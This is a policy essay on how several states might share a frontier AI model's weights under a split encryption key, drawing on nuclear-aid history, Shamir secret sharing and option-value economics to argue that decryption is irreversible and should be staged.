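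In his view, most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of building a bomb and decided against it. Protection by the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their allies' need for one, export controls and the threat of sanctions made one more expensive, and a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons took hold. Forecasters had assumed that countries able to build a bomb would do so. A supplier that has lost control of its know-how can still use alliances and sanctions to influence what a recipient chooses to do with it.

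## What decrypting shared AI weights hands over

Nuclear suppliers lost control of their know-how over years, as shipments arrived and trainees went home, but states that share an AI model could lose control of it in an afternoon. Under the arrangement considered here, several states would store the model's weights in encrypted form and split the key so that only a set number of them, acting together, could unlock the file. Unlocking it produces unencrypted weights, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run.

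As far as public sources show, no state holds part of a leading AI model's encrypted weights under a sharing arrangement. In one proposal, the research group Forethought's working note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), nine founding states would jointly build AGI, which the note defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would receive part of the encrypted weights, and the project could decrypt them only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. The encryption is meant to stop the United States, which would host half of the data centres, from taking the model for itself. Forethought attaches the condition "if technically feasible".

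### How several states can share one key

The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, but the key that encrypts the file can be very short, so it is enough to encrypt the weights once and divide the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in 1979. It is better than cutting the key into pieces, because each piece would reveal part of the key and losing one would make the key unusable. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026), a paper on factories that coordinate without revealing their data, describes the basic idea of Shamir's method. The secret becomes the constant term of a randomly chosen polynomial, and the shares are points on its curve.

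For example, suppose the secret is the number 5 and any two of three states should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. State A receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 8. State B receives the value at x = 2, which is 11, and state C receives the value at x = 3, which is 14. Two points determine a line, so any two states can work out the line and find its value at x = 0, which is the secret.

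| States that cooperate | Their shares | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 and 11 | 2 × 8 − 11 = 5 |
| B and C | 11 and 14 | 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 = 5 |
| A and C | 8 and 14 | (3 × 8 − 14) ÷ 2 = 5 |

One state alone cannot do this. State A knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1, which fits a secret of 2 with a slope of 6 as well as a secret of 7 with a slope of 1. Real systems also divide every result by a large prime number and keep the remainder, so a share does not even narrow the range of possible secrets. With the small prime 17, the three shares are still 8, 11 and 14. For each of the 17 possible secrets from 0 to 16, exactly one slope gives state A a share of 8, so A has learned nothing about the secret.

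A higher threshold needs a more complicated curve. If three states have to cooperate, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of t holders needs a polynomial whose highest power is t − 1.

### Who can decrypt and who can block

With n holders and a threshold of t, any t of them can decrypt. Any n − t + 1 of them can block decryption by refusing, because only t − 1 others remain. A lost share has the same effect as a permanent refusal, so the threshold also determines how many shares can be lost before decryption becomes impossible.

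| Rule | Holders needed to decrypt | Holders able to block | Shares the group can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The paper on factories uses the strictest rule, requiring every share for decryption, which suits firms that want to protect their own data. Under that rule, each of nine governments would have a veto, but a fire that destroyed one ministry's share could lock all of them out for good.

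Forethought's plan works out as a 6-of-9 scheme, in which any six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights and any four could block decryption. Its voting rules do not quite match its encryption. Releasing weights would need a two-thirds majority of votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could stop any release by voting against it. But if the key counted the nine founders equally, six others could decrypt the weights against its wishes, provided they had a copy of the encrypted file. Designers could close this gap by first splitting the key into two parts, giving one whole part to the United States and dividing the other among all nine founders.

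Decryption is also permanent, so those blocking it have to refuse every time somebody proposes it. A government that refuses for ten years and gives way after an election has delayed decryption by ten years.

### The step that nobody can reverse

Servers in nine countries can store encrypted copies of the weights without giving anyone the model. The danger begins when the holders use their shares of the key. In the simplest version, they combine the shares to rebuild the key and decrypt the file. Anyone who sees the rebuilt key can then open every copy of that file, and anything else locked with the same key.

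Threshold decryption opens an encrypted file without rebuilding the key. Each holder applies its share of the key to the file and produces a partial result, which is useless by itself, but enough partial results together reveal the contents. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) uses this method for a model that several institutions train together while each keeps its own data. The participants exchange their partial results, and any participant that collects the required number can recover the whole model. That participant then has readable weights on its own machine, even though the key never existed in one place.

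Sharing therefore becomes irreversible once plaintext weights reach hardware that one party controls. Until then, a party that wants the model needs the others' cooperation. Afterwards, the party with that hardware can copy the weights to a disk without asking the others.

Plaintext weights in a jointly guarded data centre are a less hopeless case, because the other states might still be able to stop their use. Forethought wants every founder's leadership to have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, though these would have no effect on a copy that somebody had already taken elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes keeping weights in a few physical locations as promising, but warns that outsiders would have to be able to verify the security there, including the protection against insiders, and that security against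 the most capable states could take many years to build.

Those locations matter even before any state asks for decryption. A company needs readable weights to train a model, so a plaintext copy exists before anything is encrypted. Splitting the key achieves little if the developer, or the state whose police can enter its buildings, keeps that copy. Forethought's plan therefore calls for very strong information security across the project as well as encryption.

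A different design would let states use a model together without any of them holding all of it. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant runs one stage of the model and passes its intermediate results to the next. The weights change over time so that pieces collected at different moments do not fit together, but the model works equally well throughout. The designers' motive is commercial, since they can sell access only if they can exclude people who do not pay. States using such a system would jointly run a form of hosted access, and a state whose stage nobody could replace could end it by leaving. A participant might still learn enough to build another model that performs equally well.

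### Changing shares, expelling holders and destroying the key

States that regret a decryption can take several measures, but these affect only later decryptions. The simplest is to change the shares. In the example, a dealer could draw a new line through the same secret, f(x) = 5 + 2x, which gives shares of 7, 9 and 11. Any two new shares still recover 5 (for example, 2 × 7 − 9 = 5). Combining an old share with a new one gives a wrong answer, such as 2 × 8 − 9 = 7.

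Expelling a holder works the same way. The dealer gives new shares to B and C and none to A, whose old 8 does not work with theirs. This only works if B and C destroy their old shares, because A could combine the 8 with B's old 11 and still get 5. New shares also leave the key unchanged, so they don't help if somebody has already rebuilt the key and written it down. In that case the holders have to encrypt the weights again under a new key and destroy the old encrypted copies, because the old key would still open them.

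The most drastic measure is for the holders to destroy the key by deleting enough shares to leave fewer than the threshold, which in the example means deleting two of the three. If nobody has kept a copy of the key, the encrypted files become permanently useless to everyone. But a state that decrypted the model last year can go on running it, because plaintext weights need no key. In the same way, someone who has learned that the secret is 5 still knows it after the shares are deleted. This is true even if the holders used threshold decryption and never assembled the full key, because the state already has the model itself.

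Nuclear weapons have a similar-looking lock, the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from using a weapon without the right code. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, recall that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wanted an equivalent for AI that rivals would also choose to use. Encryption under shared keys provides part of that, since it prevents unauthorised people from using a stored model. But a warhead is a single object that its guards can lock again, whereas decrypting the weights creates a second copy that the encryption does not protect.

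### Evidence from models that anyone can download

There are no cases of states decrypting shared weights, so the closest evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that nobody can recall all the copies after such a release. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined people can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. Developers also cannot make users install a corrected version, whereas the host of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once.

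At least one developer that releases its weights agrees that a release cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A company that promotes open models has little reason to exaggerate this drawback. Z.AI also acted on it when releasing GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

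*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the spread of risks from released weights international and irreversible. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with every safeguard deliberately removed. Licences do not solve the problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. The licence resembles the peaceful-use promises that nuclear suppliers collected, except that those suppliers sometimes had inspectors as well.

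The American government had reached the same view two years earlier. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), a report from an agency of the Commerce Department, found that developers who release weights "cannot rescind access". It gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which had released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party can control. NTIA nevertheless found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it did not rule out restrictions later. It also noted that legal takedown requests may work better against large models, because their users are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

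This evidence applies only partly to decryption by states. A public release gives copies to an unknown number of strangers, while a decryption might put one copy in one known building. A recipient that agreed to give it up could delete the file in front of inspectors, much as some countries let foreign teams remove reactor fuel. Recovery from a single willing state may therefore be possible in practice. But, as with technical drawings, the inspectors could not prove that nobody had made another copy, so the state's former partners would have to trust that none existed.

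Companies seem to have kept their closed weights secure so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though a theft by an intelligence service might never become public. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Each new state that holds plaintext weights creates another place where someone could steal them.

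### Weights and the five parts of nuclear aid

Weights are as easy to copy as a document and as useful as a finished machine. No part of nuclear aid was both, so the counterparts in the table are approximate. The comparison is an inference from the nuclear cases.

| Part of nuclear aid | Nearest counterpart in AI | What a supplier can still do after decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | No close match; advanced chips are the nearest scarce input | Refuse to sell more chips |
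| Equipment | Data centres and the chips already installed in them | Withhold repairs and replacements |
| Documents | Plaintext weights | Nothing that reaches existing copies |
| Skills | Partly built into the weights; engineers still have to run the model | Withhold advice and training not yet given |
| Continuing services | Updates, corrections, expert support, hosted access to newer models | Stop them at once |

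Copying weights costs almost nothing and can go unnoticed by outsiders. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with a nuclear programme, where intelligence agencies can fairly easily detect reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border. A supplier of nuclear aid could also keep counting uranium after relations soured. Once weights are unencrypted on someone else's computers, the supplier can no longer see how anyone uses or changes them.

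The greatest difference is in the skill a recipient needs. A recipient of drawings had to train people for years before the drawings were of much use. An AI model's weights already contain the result of its training, and a recipient can run them with existing software. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and technical expertise to run and adapt, which limits their misuse mainly to well-resourced actors. But most states able to join a key-sharing arrangement would be well-resourced, so this limit would restrain them far less than it restrains a private group.

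A recipient therefore needs less time. China worked for more than four years after the Soviet recall before it tested a bomb, while decrypted weights work as soon as the recipient has hardware to run them. The comparison is imperfect because Moscow left China with half-built plants, whereas decrypted weights are a finished product. India's CIRUS reactor, which kept running after Canada cut off its support, is a closer parallel. But CIRUS needed fuel, heavy water and a trained crew, and India could not copy it as easily as a recipient can copy weights.

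The weights do not include everything their developer knows. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training software, and a decryption agreement could leave them out too. The recipient would then be able to use the model but not necessarily build the next one, much as a country can run an imported power station without being able to design one. The recipient could still adapt the model. NTIA notes that this takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one, and that the gap will probably widen.

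Any conditions that a supplier builds into a model are weaker because the model is easy to change. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a recipient with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples. Some developers have instead tried to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have defeated the best of these methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

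Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences afterwards, since fine-tuning cannot bring back what a model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning, though it may also remove some useful abilities. A user can still supply the missing information while running the model. A supplier that wants lasting limits would have to decide on them before training, and they would be the only limits in the model itself likely to survive decryption.

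Control over chips is the supplier's best remaining leverage. A state needs enough chips to run a large model even if it has the weights, and must replace them as they fail. This leverage is weaker than control over enriched uranium, because a reactor uses up its fuel while a chip can work for years. If the supplier cut off the recipient, the recipient would keep the chips already in its data centre, as China kept the machinery that Soviet engineers left at Lanzhou.

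A supplier can also stop updates, corrections and expert advice. The recipient's model would then fall behind newer ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Hosted access is still easier to end, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a London defence institute, argues that such cut-offs may push other countries towards open-weight models, and mentions that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. States in a key-sharing arrangement would face the same pressure, and a supplier's threat to end hosted access would give them a reason to ask for decryption.

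### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Many specialists think comparing AI to nuclear technology is misleading. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London institute Chatham House, argued that nuclear weapons depend on a physical bottleneck, fissile material, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces. AI is mostly software with many uses, so inspections like the IAEA's would not work for it. Afina and Lewis suggested regulating AI like medicines instead, with audits and a staged launch for each product.

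They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. That claim is weaker now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have since released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. This does not prove that a catastrophe is likely. The argument about materials does not depend on the size of the risk, and it is as strong now as it was in 2023.

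*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, adds two objections. The first is that non-proliferation works like an export cartel, which can succeed only if its members control something nobody else can get. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken advanced ones into China on a large scale, and more efficient software reduces the number a developer needs. The second is that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

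Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about chips. They say the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies is that both need a limited physical input. They think this helps control who can build leading models but does little to stop a finished model from spreading. They are less convincing when they claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a sharp line between civilian and military use. CIRUS and China's reactor at Tuoli served both purposes, so the line was less clear in the laboratories than in the agreements.

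*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in the nuclear record. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, accepts that nuclear technology and AI differ a great deal but thinks critics overlook several uses of the comparison that do not require close similarity. The comparison supplies concepts for describing how rival states behave. It can also show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, which is a useful warning. And it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered placing all dangerous nuclear work under international control. Critics mostly attack the copying of nuclear institutions, which none of these uses justifies.

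The critics' main point strengthens the warning that a supplier cannot take back what it has shared. If suppliers could not recover drawings and skills, they have even less chance of recovering decrypted weights, which anyone can copy perfectly in a short time. The same point makes the nuclear record less reassuring. Civilian nuclear aid seldom led to weapons, partly because fissile material remained scarce after the knowledge had spread, and chips are the only comparable constraint on AI. A supplier that expected decrypted weights to take as long to matter as reactor courses did would be relying on an obstacle that may not exist.

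The warning is weaker if the encrypted model is only slightly better than models anyone can download, because decrypting it then gives the recipient little that they could not already have. Tse and colleagues similarly judge open releases by the risk that a model adds to what is already available. That added risk may be small for a model today and large for a later one, or it may shrink as open models catch up while the weights sit in storage.

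## How a state might decide whether to decrypt

A supplier that cannot recall decrypted weights can still choose whether and when to decrypt them. Governments face a similar choice before they flood a valley for a dam or fell an old forest. Economists have worked out how irreversibility should affect the timing of such decisions.

### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be slower to destroy something irreplaceable. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the benefit of holding back quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

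The simplest version has two periods. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes a tract of land that its owner can develop now, develop later or leave alone. Developing it now settles the matter for both periods. An owner who holds off keeps the undeveloped land for one period, finds out what development would bring, and then picks the better course. For AI weights, let P be the value of plaintext weights in a given year, H the value of hosted access, and E the average over the possible futures. The two choices are then worth:

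- Decrypting now: P₁ + E[P₂]
- Waiting a year: H₁ + E[max(H₂, P₂)]

The "max" means that the state picks the better option once it knows which one that is. Later economists found that the case for delay is less general when the choice is how much to do. Decryption is a yes-or-no choice, so the simple version of the argument fits it.

Suppose the states that hold a shared key are deciding whether to let one partner decrypt the model. The numbers in this example are invented. The group gains 10 a year if the partner uses plaintext weights and 6 if it uses hosted access. Relations have a 20 per cent chance of breaking down at the start of year two. A break ends hosted access, and after it the group no longer counts anything the partner does as a benefit. If the partner already has the weights when relations break down, the group loses 60.

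| Choice | Year one | Year two, no break (80%) | Year two, break (20%) | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt now | 10 | 10 | −60 | 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 |
| Wait, then decrypt if there is no break | 6 | 10 | 0 | 6 + 8 + 0 = 14 |
| Never decrypt | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 + 4.8 + 0 = 10.8 |

Waiting is better by 8. Decrypting now yields 4 more in year one and the same in year two if nothing goes wrong, so it is better only if 0.2 times the harm is less than 4, meaning the harm is below 20.

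The third row shows where the advantage of waiting comes from. With a harm of 60, even never decrypting is better than decrypting now, which accounts for 4.8 of the 8 points. The other 3.2 are the quasi-option value, the gain from being able to decide after seeing whether relations held. A government that compares only "now" and "never" leaves this out. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made the equivalent mistake. The omission matters most when the harm is moderate. At a harm of 30, decrypting now averages 12 and never decrypting averages 10.8, so such a government would decrypt now, although waiting a year would average 14. It would make the same error for any harm between 20 and 36.

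### Whether a quiet year teaches anything

Fisher points out that an option to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The two-year case favors waiting because the group learns at the start of year two whether relations have broken down, and the calculation then stops. In reality, relations can also break down after a later decryption.

Adding a third year, with another 20 per cent risk at its start, changes the answer. Decrypting after one quiet year now averages 10.8, while never decrypting averages 14.6. Decrypting in the third year averages 17.2, but only because there is no risk after the last year. If there is no last year and the risk stays at 20 per cent, the group should never decrypt, because every year it would gain 4 by decrypting against an expected loss of 12.

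A quiet year therefore helps only if it gives the group reason to lower its estimate of the risk. If 60 of 100 possible partners would never break with the group and the other 40 have an even chance of doing so each year, the risk starts at 20 per cent. One quiet year rules out the 20 who would have broken with the group by then, which leaves 20 unreliable partners among 80 and a risk of 12.5 per cent. The risk falls to 7.1 per cent after two quiet years and 3.8 per cent after three. Decryption is worthwhile once the risk is below 6.7 per cent (4 divided by 60), so the group should decrypt after the third quiet year.

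The Soviet Union faced almost exactly this test with China. Khrushchev offered China a research reactor in October 1954 and, after a period of good relations, signed the 1957 accord. A Soviet planner using this method would have recommended signing, but the two countries began quarrelling the next year.

The method fails there because it treats reliability as a fixed trait that good behaviour gradually reveals. China and the Soviet Union fell out over new events, including the shelling of Jinmen and Khrushchev's interest in a test ban, that one could hardly have predicted from the friendly years. A recipient also has reason to behave well while waiting for something. Mao backed Khrushchev in the summer of 1957 while his officials were asking for help with a bomb. Good conduct before decryption is therefore weak evidence of good conduct afterwards, when the recipient no longer needs to earn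 anything.

Key-holders can get more reliable information by waiting. Evaluators can test the model's capabilities, inspectors can check the security of the building where the partner would run it, and the holders can see how quickly models that anyone can download are catching up. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times. On a harder test of writing attack code, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result in 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in about 20.

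On those results, decrypting a leading closed model in the summer of 2026 would have given a hostile state some extra ability to attack computer networks. A year or two later, decrypting the same model might add little. But the benefit to a friendly partner would shrink too, so waiting does not automatically improve the case for decryption.

### The recipient's case for an irrevocable transfer

The calculation so far assumes that the partner accepts the wait without complaint. But a recipient may object, because the supplier can withdraw hosted access at any time and cannot take back weights it has given outright. A government that remembers how China lost its Soviet nuclear experts within weeks in the summer of 1960 has good reason to discount any access that a supplier can switch off.

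Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. On the legal site Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the June directive against Anthropic's models as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train one. Tech Policy Press reported that the government's letter was not public and that people involved disputed what had prompted it. Foreign customers therefore could not know what to avoid in future. Woodward and Rogoyski consider whether the episode was an aberration, since access returned within weeks, but they expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown it works.

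They offer satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Doubt about access was enough to make Europe, an ally, build its own system, Galileo. Russia revived its own system and China built another, and together the three cost tens of billions of dollars. The United States applies similar reasoning to itself. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told American national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

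The invented case can include this objection. A partner kept waiting might build an equally good model of its own before any break. A break would then cause the harm of 60 whether or not the group had decrypted anything. If the chance that the partner does so is q, the average from waiting falls from 14 to 14 − 12q, and decrypting becomes the better choice once q exceeds two-thirds. Decrypting might also make a break less likely. For that effect alone to make decrypting better than waiting, it would have to cut the risk from 20 per cent to below about 8.6 per cent. If both effects operated, neither would have to be as large.

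Few states could meet the first condition. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. They also say that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such work, and that no other state is credibly on the way to an independent capability. Europe's navigation system was expensive but had to be built only once, whereas a state that wants its own frontier model has to keep paying for it.

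The second condition is harder to assess. A recipient that feels trusted may be a better partner, but it also needs the supplier less. The Soviet diplomat Aleksei Brezhnev thought his country had lost its leverage over China in this way.

An irrevocable transfer of weights also doesn't guarantee lasting use of a model, because the chips that run it wear out. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models need. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on infrastructure for running models independently. Many governments can afford that, but a recipient that cannot buy replacement chips will eventually be unable to run the model. A supplier that wanted to guarantee lasting use would have to provide hardware as well.

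The recipient's argument is therefore strongest when it is a close ally with its own data centres and the model is not much better than what is already public. Decrypting the weights in that case risks little and removes a real grievance. The argument is weakest when the state has only recently become friendly and the model is far ahead of anything it could get elsewhere, though recipients would most want the weights of such a model.

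### Which nuclear lessons carry over

The following lessons for states that share a key are inferences from the nuclear cases, and each needs adjusting because AI weights differ from reactors.

By the time the Soviet Union withheld the bomb model from China, much of the enrichment machinery and training had already arrived, and the point of no return had passed. With weights, that point looks easier to identify, because it comes when decrypted weights reach hardware that one party controls. But some of a model's ability can leave earlier through distillation, in which a state with hosted access asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source account in which fear of distillation by a group linked to China was among the reasons for the June controls. Key-holders that watch only the final vote could overlook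 this loss, as well as the chips and trained staff that a recipient collects while it waits.

A state may make a permanent transfer for short-term political reasons. Khrushchev signed the 1957 accord about three months after Mao had backed him against his rivals, and China still had the machinery long after that support had lost its value. Sharing the decryption key among governments gives some protection because no leader can decide alone. It gives less when several of those governments want the same favour from the recipient at once, for example during a war in which the recipient has become a valuable ally. In that case, only a delay that outlasts the crisis would help.

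Canada and the United States learned that a vague promise does not bind when India, which had agreed to "peaceful purposes", called its nuclear explosion peaceful. A precise promise is likely to be harder to draft for AI. Hatz writes in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series of posts with a co-author, that advanced AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material and that reliable tests of its safety are still very difficult.

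Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, warns against exaggerating this difference. She points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous work, which governments had to negotiate. Key-holders would have to negotiate such a line too, and they would do well to choose conditions that inspectors can observe, such as which building holds the chips and who may enter it. They should also require the recipient to meet these conditions before decryption, because afterwards they could complain about a violation but would have no remedy for it.

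The Soviet cut-off made China more determined to succeed alone. Most states cannot afford to train a leading AI model, so a cut-off would probably lead them to change suppliers instead. After the June directive, a commentary from CEPA, a Washington policy institute, described European and Asian customers as looking for less erratic sources, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicted that countries turning away from American AI would choose Chinese products. A supplier that cuts off hosted access may therefore make its customers more dependent on a rival.

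That alternative is not secure either. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July 2026 that the United States was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models, and the protests this drew from two groups of technology companies. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights in their own storage, since a government can close a download site as easily as a hosted service.

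Most recipients of civilian nuclear aid never built weapons, which is some reassurance about what states want. The figure of 60 in the invented case is an average over all breaks, and a one-in-ten chance of losing 600 gives the same average. If AI resembled nuclear aid, most breaks would do little damage and a few would do a great deal, so a string of harmless decryptions would be weak evidence that the next one would be harmless. The reassurance is weaker for AI because fissile material, the main obstacle to a bomb, has no close counterpart. A state can also keep a file, though it becomes outdated, whereas Yugoslavia lost physicists to retirement and emigration.

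### Rules that keep the decision open

Staged release lets a group give a partner something valuable while saving the irreversible step for last. The middle stage could use chips that run a model without revealing its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a design in which each chip would hold its own private key and the weights would be encrypted so that only the chosen chips could decrypt them.

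According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), such hardware would give another state private use that nobody could revoke, while assuring the developer that the recipient could not alter the model, pass it on or remove its safeguards. Plaintext weights also give irrevocable use, but in a file that anyone can copy. If the hardware worked, it would meet most of the recipient's complaint at much lower risk than sharing plaintext weights.

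The method might not work against a determined government. According to the paper on verification, it is unlikely to survive physical attacks on the chips, such as extracting their private keys, unless designers harden them substantially. A recipient state would have the chips in its own building and could spend years attacking them. In the invented case, the middle stage is worth offering early if it reduces the expected harm from 60 to under 20. Engineers who try to break the chips could best judge whether it does.

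A group could also require more votes for each stage. The scheme below is an illustration for nine key-holders.

| Stage | Holders who must agree | Holders able to block | What the group can do after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | 5 of 9 | 5 | End the service |
| Use on secured chips | 6 of 9 | 4 | Withhold updates and new chips |
| Plaintext weights | 8 of 9, in two votes a year apart | 2 | Nothing that reaches existing copies |

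Cryptography can enforce only part of this. The 8-of-9 rule can be built into the key, but the rule for hosted access depends on the host keeping its promise, because the host of a running model already has readable weights. An 8-of-9 key is fragile, since losing two shares would lock everyone out for good. Holders would need secure backups, but each backup could also be stolen.

The second vote is meant to stop a decision made in a crisis. In the invented case, a year's delay loses 4, against an expected loss of 12 from decrypting for a partner that then breaks away. The delay would also allow time for an election or a change of leader. Khrushchev began delaying the bomb model within about a year of promising it, so such a rule might have stopped the accord. It would not have protected against a government that stayed friendly for a decade and then changed.

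Setting conditions in advance would make the decision depend less on the political mood at the time. Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments", under which development continues unless tests find that a model has reached a dangerous capability agreed beforehand. A decryption rule could work the same way, with the group agreeing on the tests and the security standard before anyone knew which partner would ask or how good the model would be. A partner that met these conditions could then expect a vote, an assurance that the Soviet letter of June 1959 did not give Mao. But someone has to set the thresholds, and an agreed test may miss a danger nobody had thought of. The group would need a way to add tests, which would also let governments raise the requirements after a partner had met them.

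Notice before decryption gives the other holders time to inspect and object, and notice before a cut-off gives the recipient time to move essential work to another model. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. They also want hospitals, utilities and similar users to rehearse switching to a fallback model. A company cannot give these assurances by itself, because a government order overrides its contracts.

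If a supplier gives a state three months' notice before cutting off access, the state can use that time to distill the model. A supplier that has just discovered a dangerous flaw may also be unable to wait. A reasonable compromise would let the supplier immediately suspend specific dangerous functions but require notice for everything else.

A supplier could also put up something it would lose by breaking its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines this idea for an American commitment to hold back in AI development. The United States might house many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States reneged. A supplier could back a promise of hosted access in the same way, since it would forfeit the chips if it ended the service. The paper also notes that a state with powerful AI might be able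 to steal back what it had put up. For a recipient, this would still be better than a bare assurance, and the weights would stay encrypted.

### What others have proposed

Published proposals mostly offer access to AI in exchange for something. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would give members its safe technology in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. According to the paper, this would be especially useful if falling costs let many countries train dangerous models.

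Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide the possibilities into sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing money. They write that tying these benefits to safety rules could draw states into international agreements, but worry that a powerful state could use the same link to coerce a weaker one. They also warn that wider access can spread dangerous capabilities. They recommend starting at once with low-risk forms, such as digital infrastructure for poorer countries, and discussing the more ambitious ones in a dedicated forum. Decrypting a leading model's weights would be one of the most ambitious forms. A supplier can stop providing money or computing services after a year and learn from its mistakes, but it cannot take back decrypted weights.

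*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) models a programme led by the United States and its allies on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. According to Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy, members would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits widely, and together deny essential inputs to states that stay out. Another proposal in the review, "NPT+", would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, subject to norms on its use and a duty to share benefits. It comes closest to a group of key-holders, and it relies less on intrusive inspection than most plans.

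Hatz and her co-author doubt that the Atoms for Peace bargain would transfer easily to AI. Eisenhower could offer reactors because the United States had a large lead, whereas intense competition makes it hard for leading AI states to credibly promise to put safety first. Denying chips to outsiders could also deepen the rivalry it is meant to manage. These doubts are more about the bargain than about sharing itself. A decryption rule could avoid some of them, since it needs agreement only among the states that hold the key.

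Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August 2026, describe no arrangement that places a model's weights under shared keys. They found that access to leading models depended mainly on the export offices of two states, companies' terms of service and ad hoc deals between governments. In one such deal, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus, whose chips remain American. An agreement on shared weights could exist without being public, but governments that wanted one would have no published treaty text to copy.
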